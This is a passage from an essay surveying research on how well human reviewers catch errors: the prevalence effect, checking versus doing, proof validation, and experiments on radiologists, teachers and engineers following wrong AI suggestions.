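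Bilalić and colleagues object to several of the reversals because the studies tested people outside their field of expertise. In Wiley's experiment, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word puzzle designed to make them think of baseball, but knowing baseball does not make someone an expert in word puzzles. In another study, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a more carefully controlled replication found the opposite. Expert bridge players had trouble when researchers changed the rules in a basic way, yet they still beat the novices.

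Many of these experiments also deliberately used tasks in which a good habit gives the wrong answer, and such tasks may be rare in ordinary work. On tasks that represent the job, experts usually do better, as the fingerprint analysts did. Defenders of the view can accept this and still argue that review exists partly for unusual cases. How much that argument matters depends on how often reviewers meet such cases, which can't be learned from an experiment built around them.

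Patel and colleagues (2011) came closer to ordinary work in *Recovery at the Edge of Error*, a critical care study that set out to debunk "the myth of the infallible expert". In part of the research, clinicians looked for errors planted in patient cases. Both senior physicians and trainees missed some, but they tended to catch different ones. Senior physicians were better at catching errors that required combining several facts, while the errors trainees caught were more often procedural. Expertise helped with the harder errors but still left some uncaught, which supports a modest version of both views.

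### When errors become rare

Most experiments on finding errors include many errors, which makes catches easy to count. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

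Training does not remove the tendency to miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

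*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) explains searchers' errors when targets are rare as a change in their threshold, with sensitivity staying about the same.

This change is partly sensible. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

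β = (share of sound items ÷ share of faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

The first fraction grows as errors become rarer, so the threshold should rise. The reviewer described earlier flagged 80% of errors and 10% of sound items when one item in ten was faulty. Her threshold was the best one if a missed error is about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the agent improves until only one item in a hundred is faulty, while that ratio and her sensitivity stay the same. At her new best threshold, she would catch about 39% of errors and flag about 0.8% of sound items.

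| In 1,000 items | One in ten faulty | One in a hundred faulty, old threshold | One in a hundred faulty, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 8 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Sound items flagged | 90 | 99 | 8 |

The better agent still leaves fewer errors in the accepted work, six instead of 20. But the reviewer now misses most of the errors it makes, and an organisation that had tested her on a batch with many seeded errors would still believe she catches 80%. If she kept her old threshold, she would catch more, but only about one in 13 of her flags would be correct.

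The right threshold for flagging errors depends on how much harm a miss does. For a child's prescription, a missed error may do thousands of times as much harm as a false alarm, so the reviewer should keep a low threshold however rare errors become. Telling her so may not be enough. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting searchers to adopt a better threshold, and most failed. A series of short retraining periods, in which targets were common and searchers received full feedback, did work. Organisations could try something similar by mixing planted errors into real work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The experiments used images, though, so the size of the effect may differ for reports or code.

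### Confidence that carries over into the next field

An agent can work on many subjects, so its users will often review work slightly outside the field they know best. This can lead to what Mars calls "transitive expert error", in which an expert applies reasoning that is sound in her own field to a neighbouring field that looks similar but works differently.

Mars describes two mechanisms. Shared vocabulary and familiar-looking patterns lead the expert to treat the new problem as one she knows. She then keeps her professional confidence, partly because other people still defer to her. A beginner feels unsure and proceeds carefully, but the expert feels no doubt that would prompt her to check. Thinking harder may not help, because she would still be using the methods of her own field.

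The error should be most likely when the two fields use the same words for different things, when other people want an immediate answer, and when feedback arrives late. "Transmission", for example, means one thing to an infectious disease specialist and another to a financial analyst. Mars's main case is the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts trained in physics and mathematics modeled markets with equations that had worked for physical systems. But unlike particles, traders react to models and to each other, and the worst failures appeared only years after firms had adopted the models.

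Mars distinguishes this from ordinary overconfidence, in which a person misjudges her ability within a single field. An expert who makes a transitive error may judge her ability accurately in her own field and misjudge it only when she moves outside that field without noticing.

Kahneman and Klein's point that expertise is often uneven within a profession supports the weaker claim in this purely theoretical argument, that skill may not carry over. The stronger claim is that skill in one field makes people worse than beginners in the next, and the financial crisis is poor evidence for it. As Mars says, people without training in physics would not have built those models, but they might not have judged them any better. Mars also relies repeatedly on a 1999 paper by Hinds about how well experts predict novices' performance, not how well they judge work in a neighbouring field.

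Researchers could test this directly by having accountants who know one country's tax rules and people with no accounting background review an agent's returns for another country. Some of the seeded errors would be entries that are correct under the rules the accountants know but wrong under the other country's. If Mars is right, the accountants should catch fewer of these errors than the untrained group and be more confident in their verdicts. If their skill simply fails to carry over, the two groups should do about equally well.

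## The view that checking is a skill of its own

Some people hold that a person can learn to check work without being able to do it. An accountant who learned to check tax returns by preparing them could, on this view, have learned to check them without preparing any.

The clearest support for this view comes from tasks where finding an answer is much harder than checking it. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. Working by hand, she would divide by the primes in order, starting with 2, and would get a remainder 23 times before reaching 89, which goes into 8,633 exactly 97 times. Anyone given 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication, even without knowing how to begin the search.

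This advantage depends on what the answer claims. If an agent wrongly reports that 8,633 is prime, the reviewer has nothing to multiply and must repeat the search for factors to find the mistake. Agents often make claims like this, for example that no cheaper supplier exists or that no court decision contradicts an argument.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about AI in university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer with little effort and without rebuilding it, such as putting a proposed solution back into an equation or confirming that a probability lies between 0 and 1. An unbounded check has no such shortcut. According to Osano, a person who judges whether a model suits a situation, or whether a convincing step in a proof really holds, needs about as much skill as the person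 who does the work. Often the judge needs more, since it is easier to avoid a plausible mistake than to spot one. Osano concludes that students should delegate only what they can verify independently.

Some bounded checks establish more than others. Substituting a number into an equation shows whether it is a solution. Checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1 gives very little evidence that it is correct, since 0.7 passes even if the right value is 0.2.

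An unbounded question can also remain after every bounded check has passed. Suppose an agent uses an exponential formula, in which growth never slows, to predict the size of a herd that starts at 100 animals and grows continuously at a rate of 10% a year. A logistic formula, in which growth slows as the herd approaches a limit of 10,000, gives nearly the same figure after five years (164 animals instead of 165), but after 50 years it gives about 6,000 instead of about 14,800. A reviewer can confirm that each formula solves its own equation and fits the early counts. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the animals will run short of food or space. An ecologist would ask about that, and a farmer who could not write either formula might ask too.

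Most real work needs both types of check.

| Work | A check with a clear answer | A question that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation of what a family would save | Does the multiplication come out the same? | Are these the prices this family would pay? |
| A program with tests | Does it pass the tests? | Do the tests cover everything it has to do? |
| A legal argument | Do the cited cases exist and contain the quoted words? | Has the agent missed a case that the other side would use? |
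| A research design | Is the sample size calculated correctly? | Could something other than the treatment explain the result? |

Tests turn part of an open question into yes-or-no questions, but someone has to think of them. If an agent writes a program that sorts a shop's prices but drops repeated ones, the program will pass every test in which all the prices differ. A shopkeeper who can't program may well think of trying two items at the same price. She is using her knowledge of shops, so this example separates checking from skill in programming, but not from domain expertise.

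Similarly, a reader who has never run an experiment can check whether more people dropped out of one group than the other, if someone has taught her to. A list of such questions turns one open-ended check into several specific ones, but it can't include a fault that nobody has thought of. So how far checking can be separated from doing depends largely on how much of a task reviewers can break up this way.

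### How students and mathematicians judge proofs

Checking a mathematical proof is largely unbounded, and researchers have watched people do it. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates who were about a month into a course on writing proofs. The theorem was that if the square of a whole number is divisible by 3, the number is too. The students tried to prove it, then judged four arguments by earlier students. Selden and Selden consider only one of the four a proof.

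At first, the students judged the arguments correctly 46% of the time and were unsure 28% of the time. The interviewer never told them which arguments were correct, but answered general questions about proofs and asked things like where a letter in the argument had come from. By the end of a second reading, when the students had to choose, 81% of their verdicts were right. Forcing a choice explains only part of the improvement, because tossing a coin for every unsure case would have made about 61% right.

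One argument assumed that a number was a multiple of 3 and showed that its square was too. This is the converse of the theorem, which says that if a number's square is a multiple of 3, so is the number. Only two students rejected the argument at first, but seven did by the end.

These interviews give some support to both sides. Only the two students who had proved the theorem themselves recognised that this argument proved the converse. However, one of them misread another argument because it resembled her own false start. KC, a student who had not managed to prove the theorem, judged one argument correctly at first and all four by the end.

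Selden and Selden see constructing and checking a proof as parts of one process. People check a proof as they write it, and checkers often have to build small proofs to fill gaps. But they think constructing a proof usually requires more ideas to come to mind at the right time, while a checker can mostly read from beginning to end.

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave eight research mathematicians the same four arguments and up to four harder ones. Seven first worked out what an argument assumed and what kind of proof it was before checking individual lines. One rejected the converse argument as soon as he reached the wrong assumption.

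In 77 cases, a mathematician was unsure about a line and then found a reason to accept it. They constructed a small proof in only 15 of these cases, reasoned informally in 33, and relied on examples in 19. One mathematician accepted a claim about all whole numbers after trying a few. An author could not use this reasoning in a written proof, so checking a proof was in some ways less demanding than writing one.

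Checking still depended on knowledge of the subject. The mathematicians said their understanding of number theory helped them decide when examples were good enough. One relied on his intuition in his own field, but would check every step in a field he did not understand. None of the eight specialised in number theory, and four could not decide whether one step in a published proof was justified.

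People may describe their own checking inaccurately, so *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six arguments. All 12 mathematicians rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes. The students rejected them in 26 of 54 verdicts (48%), about what guessing would give.

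Five of the 12 mathematicians and seven of the 18 students rejected the argument that Selden and Selden consider valid. If the argument is valid, the mathematicians had a much higher catch rate than the students and about the same false alarm rate (42% compared with 39%). But it isn't clear that these were false alarms. One mathematician complained that the argument had most of the ingredients of a proof in the wrong order.

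The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, but the students spent 55% of it looking at formulas and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly between neighbouring lines. In the argument that Inglis and Alcock analysed most closely, the mathematicians did this especially where a line depended on an unstated reason. They were probably asking why one line followed from the previous one, a habit that a teacher could describe to a student.

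In the eye-tracking study, mathematicians had on average spent half their reading time on a proof before they looked at its last line. This does not match Weber's interviews, where several mathematicians said they first skimmed a proof to get the big picture. An expert who trains reviewers by describing her own method may therefore be teaching one she does not use.

Experts also disagree about what counts as correct. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found that 109 mathematicians disagreed substantially about a single calculus argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that 94 mathematicians agreed strongly on typical proofs, but not on a visual argument or a computer-assisted one. Nine mathematicians in *The role of authorial context in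 mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or a student had written them. Reviewers who treat an agent like a colleague may accept steps that they would question in a student's work.

Mathematicians write proofs as well as check them, so comparing them with students can't show which of these activities made them good at checking.

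### Players, coaches and sports journalists

*Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared ten professional players with ten novices and ten expert watchers, who watched the game for a living without playing it (five coaches and five sports journalists). Everyone saw video clips of free shots that stopped at one of ten points, then said whether the ball would go in or that they did not know.

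| | Correct | Wrong | Correct when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 67% | 4% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Novices | 40% | 10% | 80% |

The players did better even when the clip stopped before the ball left the shooter's hand, so they must have been reading the shooter's body. The coaches and journalists made more predictions than the novices, but were wrong more often when they did. Their differences from the novices could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that years of watching improved their accuracy. In signal detection terms, they may have become more willing to answer without becoming more sensitive.

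A second experiment measured how strongly people's hand and forearm muscles responded to a magnetic pulse to the brain while they watched basketball shots and football kicks. In both players and watchers, the response was stronger for the shots. Only the players showed a response at specific moments of shots that would miss.

The result is evidence against the view that checking is a separate skill, at least for fast judgements about movement. But predicting a shot within a second is very different from reviewing finished work. Once the ball is close to the basket, everyone can see where it is going. Aglioti and colleagues also did not test a coach's usual work, which is to figure out why a player keeps missing and what to change, with time to watch the recording again.

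### Knowing a field without practising it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe interactional expertise, a kind of knowledge that the basketball experiment could not measure. It is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work. Collins had never done research on gravitational waves, but he had spent years talking with physicists who did. In a test, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and other physicists in the field could not reliably tell which answers were his.

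A person with interactional expertise could be a good reviewer of an agent's work, because she would know which questions specialists ask, which assumptions they argue about and what sounds wrong to them. But the test measured only whether someone could answer questions like a physicist, not whether she could find the error in a physicist's calculation. Collins and Evans also think that people acquire this expertise by spending a long time with practitioners, so someone who has just asked an agent for a report could not acquire it quickly.

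Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers people who know even less about the subject, and asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that the layperson can try to assess either the issue itself or the reliability of the people who testify about it. Goldman chooses the second approach because experts have too great an advantage over the layperson in assessing the issue.

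He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts offer and how well they answer each other, whether other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the most useful. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will happen, but she can look at the sky on the predicted day. A claim she can't check now may therefore become easy to check later. Agreement counts for less if the experts who agree have copied one another. Three agents that run on the same model could agree for a similar reason.

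Evidence such as an agent's track record helps people choose a source but is much less help in catching an individual error. If an agent gets 95 of 100 reports right, a reviewer who relies only on its track record will accept all 100 and miss the five that are wrong. Disagreement between agents is more useful to her. If two agents give different answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong, so she knows which report needs a specialist, even though she hasn't located the error.

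### Why most good critics have done the work

The main objection to this view is that most good critics learned by doing the work themselves. The mathematicians who rejected every clearly faulty argument all do research, and professions usually choose senior practitioners as reviewers. Doing the work also exposes people to their own mistakes. Osano's argument gives a reason why this experience might matter most for unbounded checks, where no rule specifies what a reviewer should look at.

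People who think checking is a separate skill can reply that professions rarely let anyone learn it on its own. A firm that promotes its best drafters to reviewers will naturally have reviewers who can draft. In some jobs, though, people learn to judge things they never make, as radiologists do with nodules. Inglis and Alcock mention chicken sexers, who sort day-old chicks by sex with more than 98% accuracy but apparently can't explain how.

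These examples show that people can sometimes judge things they cannot produce. But a chicken sexer answers the same question repeatedly, and the question has a definite answer, which are good conditions for learning. A person who reviews an agent's legal research faces a different question each time and may never learn whether she was right. I know of no one who learned to judge open-ended work entirely by judging it.

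### What the view predicts about training

If checking is a separate skill, people who practise judging work and get feedback on their judgments should catch more errors without getting better at producing the work. An hour of this practice should improve reviewing more than an hour spent producing the work. Practitioners who are equally good at a task should also differ consistently in how well they review it. Testing these predictions requires a separate score for each skill. In one attempt to measure verification, Ma and colleagues asked people to criticise a flawed analysis without AI.

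Proofs would suit an experiment that compares training in writing with training in checking. Researchers could take students who cannot yet prove a set of theorems and have one group practise writing proofs, while a second group judges finished arguments and gets an explanation after each verdict. Both groups would then write and judge new proofs. The arguments the second group practises on would have to include plenty of sound ones, because students who see mostly faulty arguments may just learn to reject more of them.

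The type of error would matter as well. If the students who practised judging caught only the kinds of mistake they had seen before, they would have learned only to recognise those kinds. Catching a new kind, such as a missing step that they had to work out for themselves, would be much stronger evidence for a general skill of checking. If Osano is right, they would probably struggle to do this unless they could nearly write the proof.

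Inglis and Alcock propose teaching readers to decide whether a step needs an unstated reason, work out what the reason is, and judge whether it holds. They think short training materials might be enough, but warn that experts' strategies may depend on knowledge that novices lack. If so, the training should work better for a contract manager who has spent years discussing contracts with lawyers than for someone reading their first contract.

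## Do experienced reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions better?

The simplest test is to show a reviewer one case, such as an X-ray, with an AI suggestion that the experimenters know is wrong. If expertise protects against automation bias, experienced reviewers should follow fewer of these suggestions than beginners. Most of these experiments are in radiology, where experience levels are easy to tell apart and specialists can usually agree on the right answer.

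### Mammograms with the wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on next steps. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestion was right for all ten practice images and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

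When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the inexperienced group, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the very experienced group's average experience as more than 15 years. Dratsch said in the release that he had expected an effect on less experienced radiologists but was surprised by the effect on highly experienced ones.

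Extensive experience seems to have helped. But the moderately experienced radiologists did only five points better than the beginners, and the very experienced group had only five members.

The comparison also lacks a baseline. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested how the radiologists read without AI. If the inexperienced group would have got 40% of the 12 images right on their own, and the very experienced group 65%, then the wrong suggestions lowered each group's accuracy by about 20 points. In that case, the experienced radiologists scored higher only because they read mammograms better, not because they were harder to mislead.

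In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats results from simulated reading experiments and from trials without the necessary comparison as signals that need further testing. He concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### The same readers with and without AI

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial detection software and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had made a genuine error, marking something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

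Without the software, the three residents (doctors still training as specialists), three general radiologists and three specialists in brain imaging rated 60% to 63% of these harmless spots as certainly normal, with little difference between the groups. When they could see the false marks, the residents rated only 23% as certainly normal and the general radiologists 47%, while the brain imaging specialists stayed at 63%. The residents also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. Only the residents' changes were statistically significant.

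This is the clearest evidence that experience helps, because the three groups started from almost the same level. However, each group had only three people. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding the software had marked, even one they doubted, because of possible legal consequences. A reviewer in that position may recognise that a suggestion is wrong and still follow it.

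*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the health workers who take X-rays, looked for signs of injury or disease in images of hands and arms. The AI was a real model that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations. Participants first gave their own verdict, then saw a map of the areas that had influenced the model, and finally saw the model's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. For one patient, the model gave the wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

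When the model was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. Students also said more often that the diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for radiographers). The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only three examinations, often on a phone. The before-and-after comparison is also rough, because the early verdicts were about single images and the later ones about whole examinations.

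The radiographers' results also show why it is important to compare accuracy with and without AI. On examinations the model got wrong, seeing its diagnosis lowered the radiographers' accuracy by about four points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. On those it got right, seeing its diagnosis raised their accuracy by about 15 points, from 50.5% to 65.2%. The harm from wrong advice isn't visible in the figures with AI alone, because they are nearly the same whether the model was right or wrong.

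The most recent follow-up, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented patients. Each case included a written description of the breast images and an "AI estimated malignancy risk". Half of the residents saw estimates that fitted the cases, and the other half saw estimates that were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

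Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost equally well with right and wrong estimates, at 90.7% and 89.3%. These senior residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong, while the junior residents' fell from 4 to 3.

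| Study and measure | Readers | Comparison | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct category | 11 inexperienced | 79.7% (right suggestion) | 19.8% |
| | 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% (right suggestion) | 24.8% |
| | 5 very experienced | 82.3% (right suggestion) | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: harmless spot rated certainly normal | 3 residents | 63% (no AI) | 23% |
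| | 3 general radiologists | 60% (no AI) | 47% |
| | 3 brain imaging specialists | 63% (no AI) | 63% |
| Rainey and colleagues: correct diagnosis | 54 students | 59.0% (no AI) | 49.4% |
| | 40 radiographers | 68.6% (no AI) | 64.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct next step | 10 junior residents | 77.3% (right suggestion) | 45.3% |
| | 10 senior residents | 90.7% (right suggestion) | 89.3% |

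In all four studies, the least experienced readers lost the most from wrong AI suggestions. They can also gain the most from correct ones, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out.

It is harder to say how much protection experience gives. Accuracy hardly changed among residents with four or five years of training, but fell 37 points among radiologists with more than 15 years' experience. Much of this difference is probably because the residents worked from written cases. Someone had already described the images, so the senior residents only had to notice that the description and the estimate disagreed. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to interpret the image herself, and the AI's suggestion may influence what she sees. If so, experience protects best when the evidence against the AI's answer is already explicit.

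### How often the AI was wrong

Reviewers tend to miss rare errors, so the AI's error rate matters to the result. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with advice from an invented system that was right 86% of the time. The medical students followed its wrong advice most, followed by the least experienced doctors. These two groups were also the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Beginners in this study were therefore worse at telling good advice from bad, which is a different weakness from following advice too readily.

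| Task | The "AI" | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | Simulated | 12 of 40 test images, none of the 10 practice images |
| Brain scans (Kim and colleagues) | Commercial software | 10 of 20 scans, chosen by the researchers |
| Hand and arm X-rays (Rainey and colleagues) | Research model | 9 of 21 examinations |
| Written breast cases (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Estimates from a language model, half of them deliberately wrong | Half of the cases |
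| Ear infections | Simulated | 14% |

Readers have good reason to distrust an AI that is wrong in a third or half of the cases. In the X-ray study, both groups' average trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 5 after only three examinations. These experiments may therefore make both beginners and experts look more resistant than they would be with a tool that is nearly always right.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

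The brain scan study tested only false marks. Many of its readers assumed that commercial software must be good at finding aneurysms and worried little about any it might have missed.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues of this other kind of error, in which the AI misses a cancer. Ten mammography readers read cases without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. When the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods.

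False marks had the opposite effect. On normal images that the tool had marked, the readers' median rate of correct all-clears rose from 21% to 39%, possibly because the tool gave each mark a score and a low score reassured them. The report does not divide the readers by experience, so the study cannot show whether senior readers did better on the missed cancers. It does suggest that qualified readers can be good at rejecting a wrong mark but still vulnerable when there is no mark, as with the problems that an agent overlooks.

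Older evidence had already suggested that computer help can make good mammogram readers perform worse. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed the readings of 50 professionals who had judged 180 mammograms with and without computer prompts. The prompts hindered the better readers, an effect that common assessment methods can miss. This is likely because good readers find cancers that the software misses, and may overlook them if they search less carefully where it shows no prompt. The software is now outdated, but current tools also miss cancers.

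### Does experience predict who benefits?

The largest study of this question found little sign that experienced reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions better than less experienced ones. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined how AI affected 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists the AI helped. Yu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a link because they used smaller, less diverse samples.

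This result also comes from an earlier stage of the research, and it contradicts the newer experiments less directly than it seems to, because it combines the effects of right and wrong AI suggestions. A beginner who gains a lot from right suggestions and loses a lot from wrong ones can end up with the same overall effect as an expert who changes little in response to either. Still, the result is a reason not to base a rule on three specialists or ten senior residents.

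Later work combining many studies has not settled the matter. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that seniority significantly predicted doctors' accuracy with AI only after accounting for image type, with junior doctors doing worse than senior ones. But accuracy with AI partly reflects how well doctors do without it, so this doesn't measure resistance to wrong suggestions either.

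A doctor who ignored the AI completely would never follow a wrong suggestion, but would also never benefit from a right one. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners assessed images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended up with the wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it, and less likely to correct a wrong one when the AI was right. A study that counts only wrong suggestions would miss these errors.

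### What reviewers believe about the source

A reviewer may also treat a suggestion differently depending on who or what she thinks produced it. Two recent experiments kept the work the same and changed only the label saying who or what had produced it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The experiment randomly varied whether the work deserved an 8 or a 2, and whether the mark appeared to come from a colleague or an AI system.

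When teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, their own marks ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if the harsh one was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark they saw was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

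A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points too low, so the teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error whichever label they saw. The AI label had a small effect by comparison. Seeing any mark at all may have mattered more, but the experiment had no group that graded the work without one.

The teachers averaged about 20 years' experience, and the effect of the label did not vary significantly with experience. The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a higher degree, humanities teachers and those most confident with technology, but some of these differences are uncertain. Because the teachers had the correct answers in front of them, the task required little knowledge of the subject and measured their willingness to overrule a mark they could see was wrong.

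Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent. This is somewhat at odds with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both the harsh and the generous versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying the marks they had already given.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. Randomly varied labels showed the author's rank, either junior (Level 1) or senior (Principal), and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author. But reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

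The reviewers' own seniority did not significantly change this bias. Real reviewing can show a similar pattern. In the UK's breast screening service, where two people read each mammogram, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that the readers agreed more often when the first was more experienced than the second, but found no harm to the service's results.

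Several differences could explain why the two label experiments disagree. The teachers reviewed a judgement that an AI had supposedly made by itself, while the engineers reviewed code that a colleague had written using AI as a tool. The engineers were also more familiar with AI, since 97.8% of them generated code with it and about a quarter of the teachers had never tried generative AI. Yet familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers most confident with technology were among those who deferred most. Some engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message above the code.

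The experiments also measured different things. The teachers had an error to correct. Three of the four pieces of code contained seeded bugs, but Butler and colleagues report ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs the reviewers found. So a senior author's name may make code look better without making reviewers miss more bugs. The number of comments, at least, did not change with the author's rank.

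### Disagreeing with an AI's score

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) counted the errors that reviewers caught. Twelve raters scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, on a scale of 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were planted errors, at least two points away from the original scores.

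The raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They told wrong scores from correct ones about as well as the hypothetical Reviewer B in the first section (a d′ of about 1.1), but were much less ready to object. They caught 55% of errors that were four points out and 29% of those that were two points out. They also caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%), which is consistent with the Greek teachers' greater tolerance of a harsh AI.

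The raters revised only 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But the raters had already scored each video themselves, so keeping their own score was often the right response to a wrong suggestion. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the planted score, which is about 4% of all the ratings where the AI's score was a planted error.

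Scoring the video before seeing the AI's answer may have protected the raters. The X-ray participants also gave their own verdict first, and lost four to ten points to wrong advice. In the brain scan study, the researchers told readers to look at the software's marks before the original images. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the order caused the difference in results, but a person who hands a whole task to an agent will usually have no earlier answer of their own to go back to.

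The study can't show whether expertise helped, because it had no group of novices. Its "experts" needed only a degree and some teaching experience. All 12 experts had accepted a video that placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, an error the AI had correctly flagged. One rater commented that they did not know enough to judge it.

### A design that would settle the question

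An experiment could separate skill at reading cases from resistance to wrong suggestions by showing each case with no suggestion, a right one or a wrong one. Each reader would see a case only once, in a randomly chosen version. The harm from wrong advice is a group's accuracy without a suggestion minus its accuracy with a wrong one. The benefit of right advice is its accuracy with a right suggestion minus its accuracy without one. Measuring both would show whether a group resists wrong advice only because it ignores all advice.

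The wrong suggestions should include missed problems as well as false marks, since readers may handle them differently. Half the readers should answer before seeing the suggestion and half after. All readers should first take a test without AI, because the better readers in the 2013 mammography study were not necessarily those with the most years in the job.

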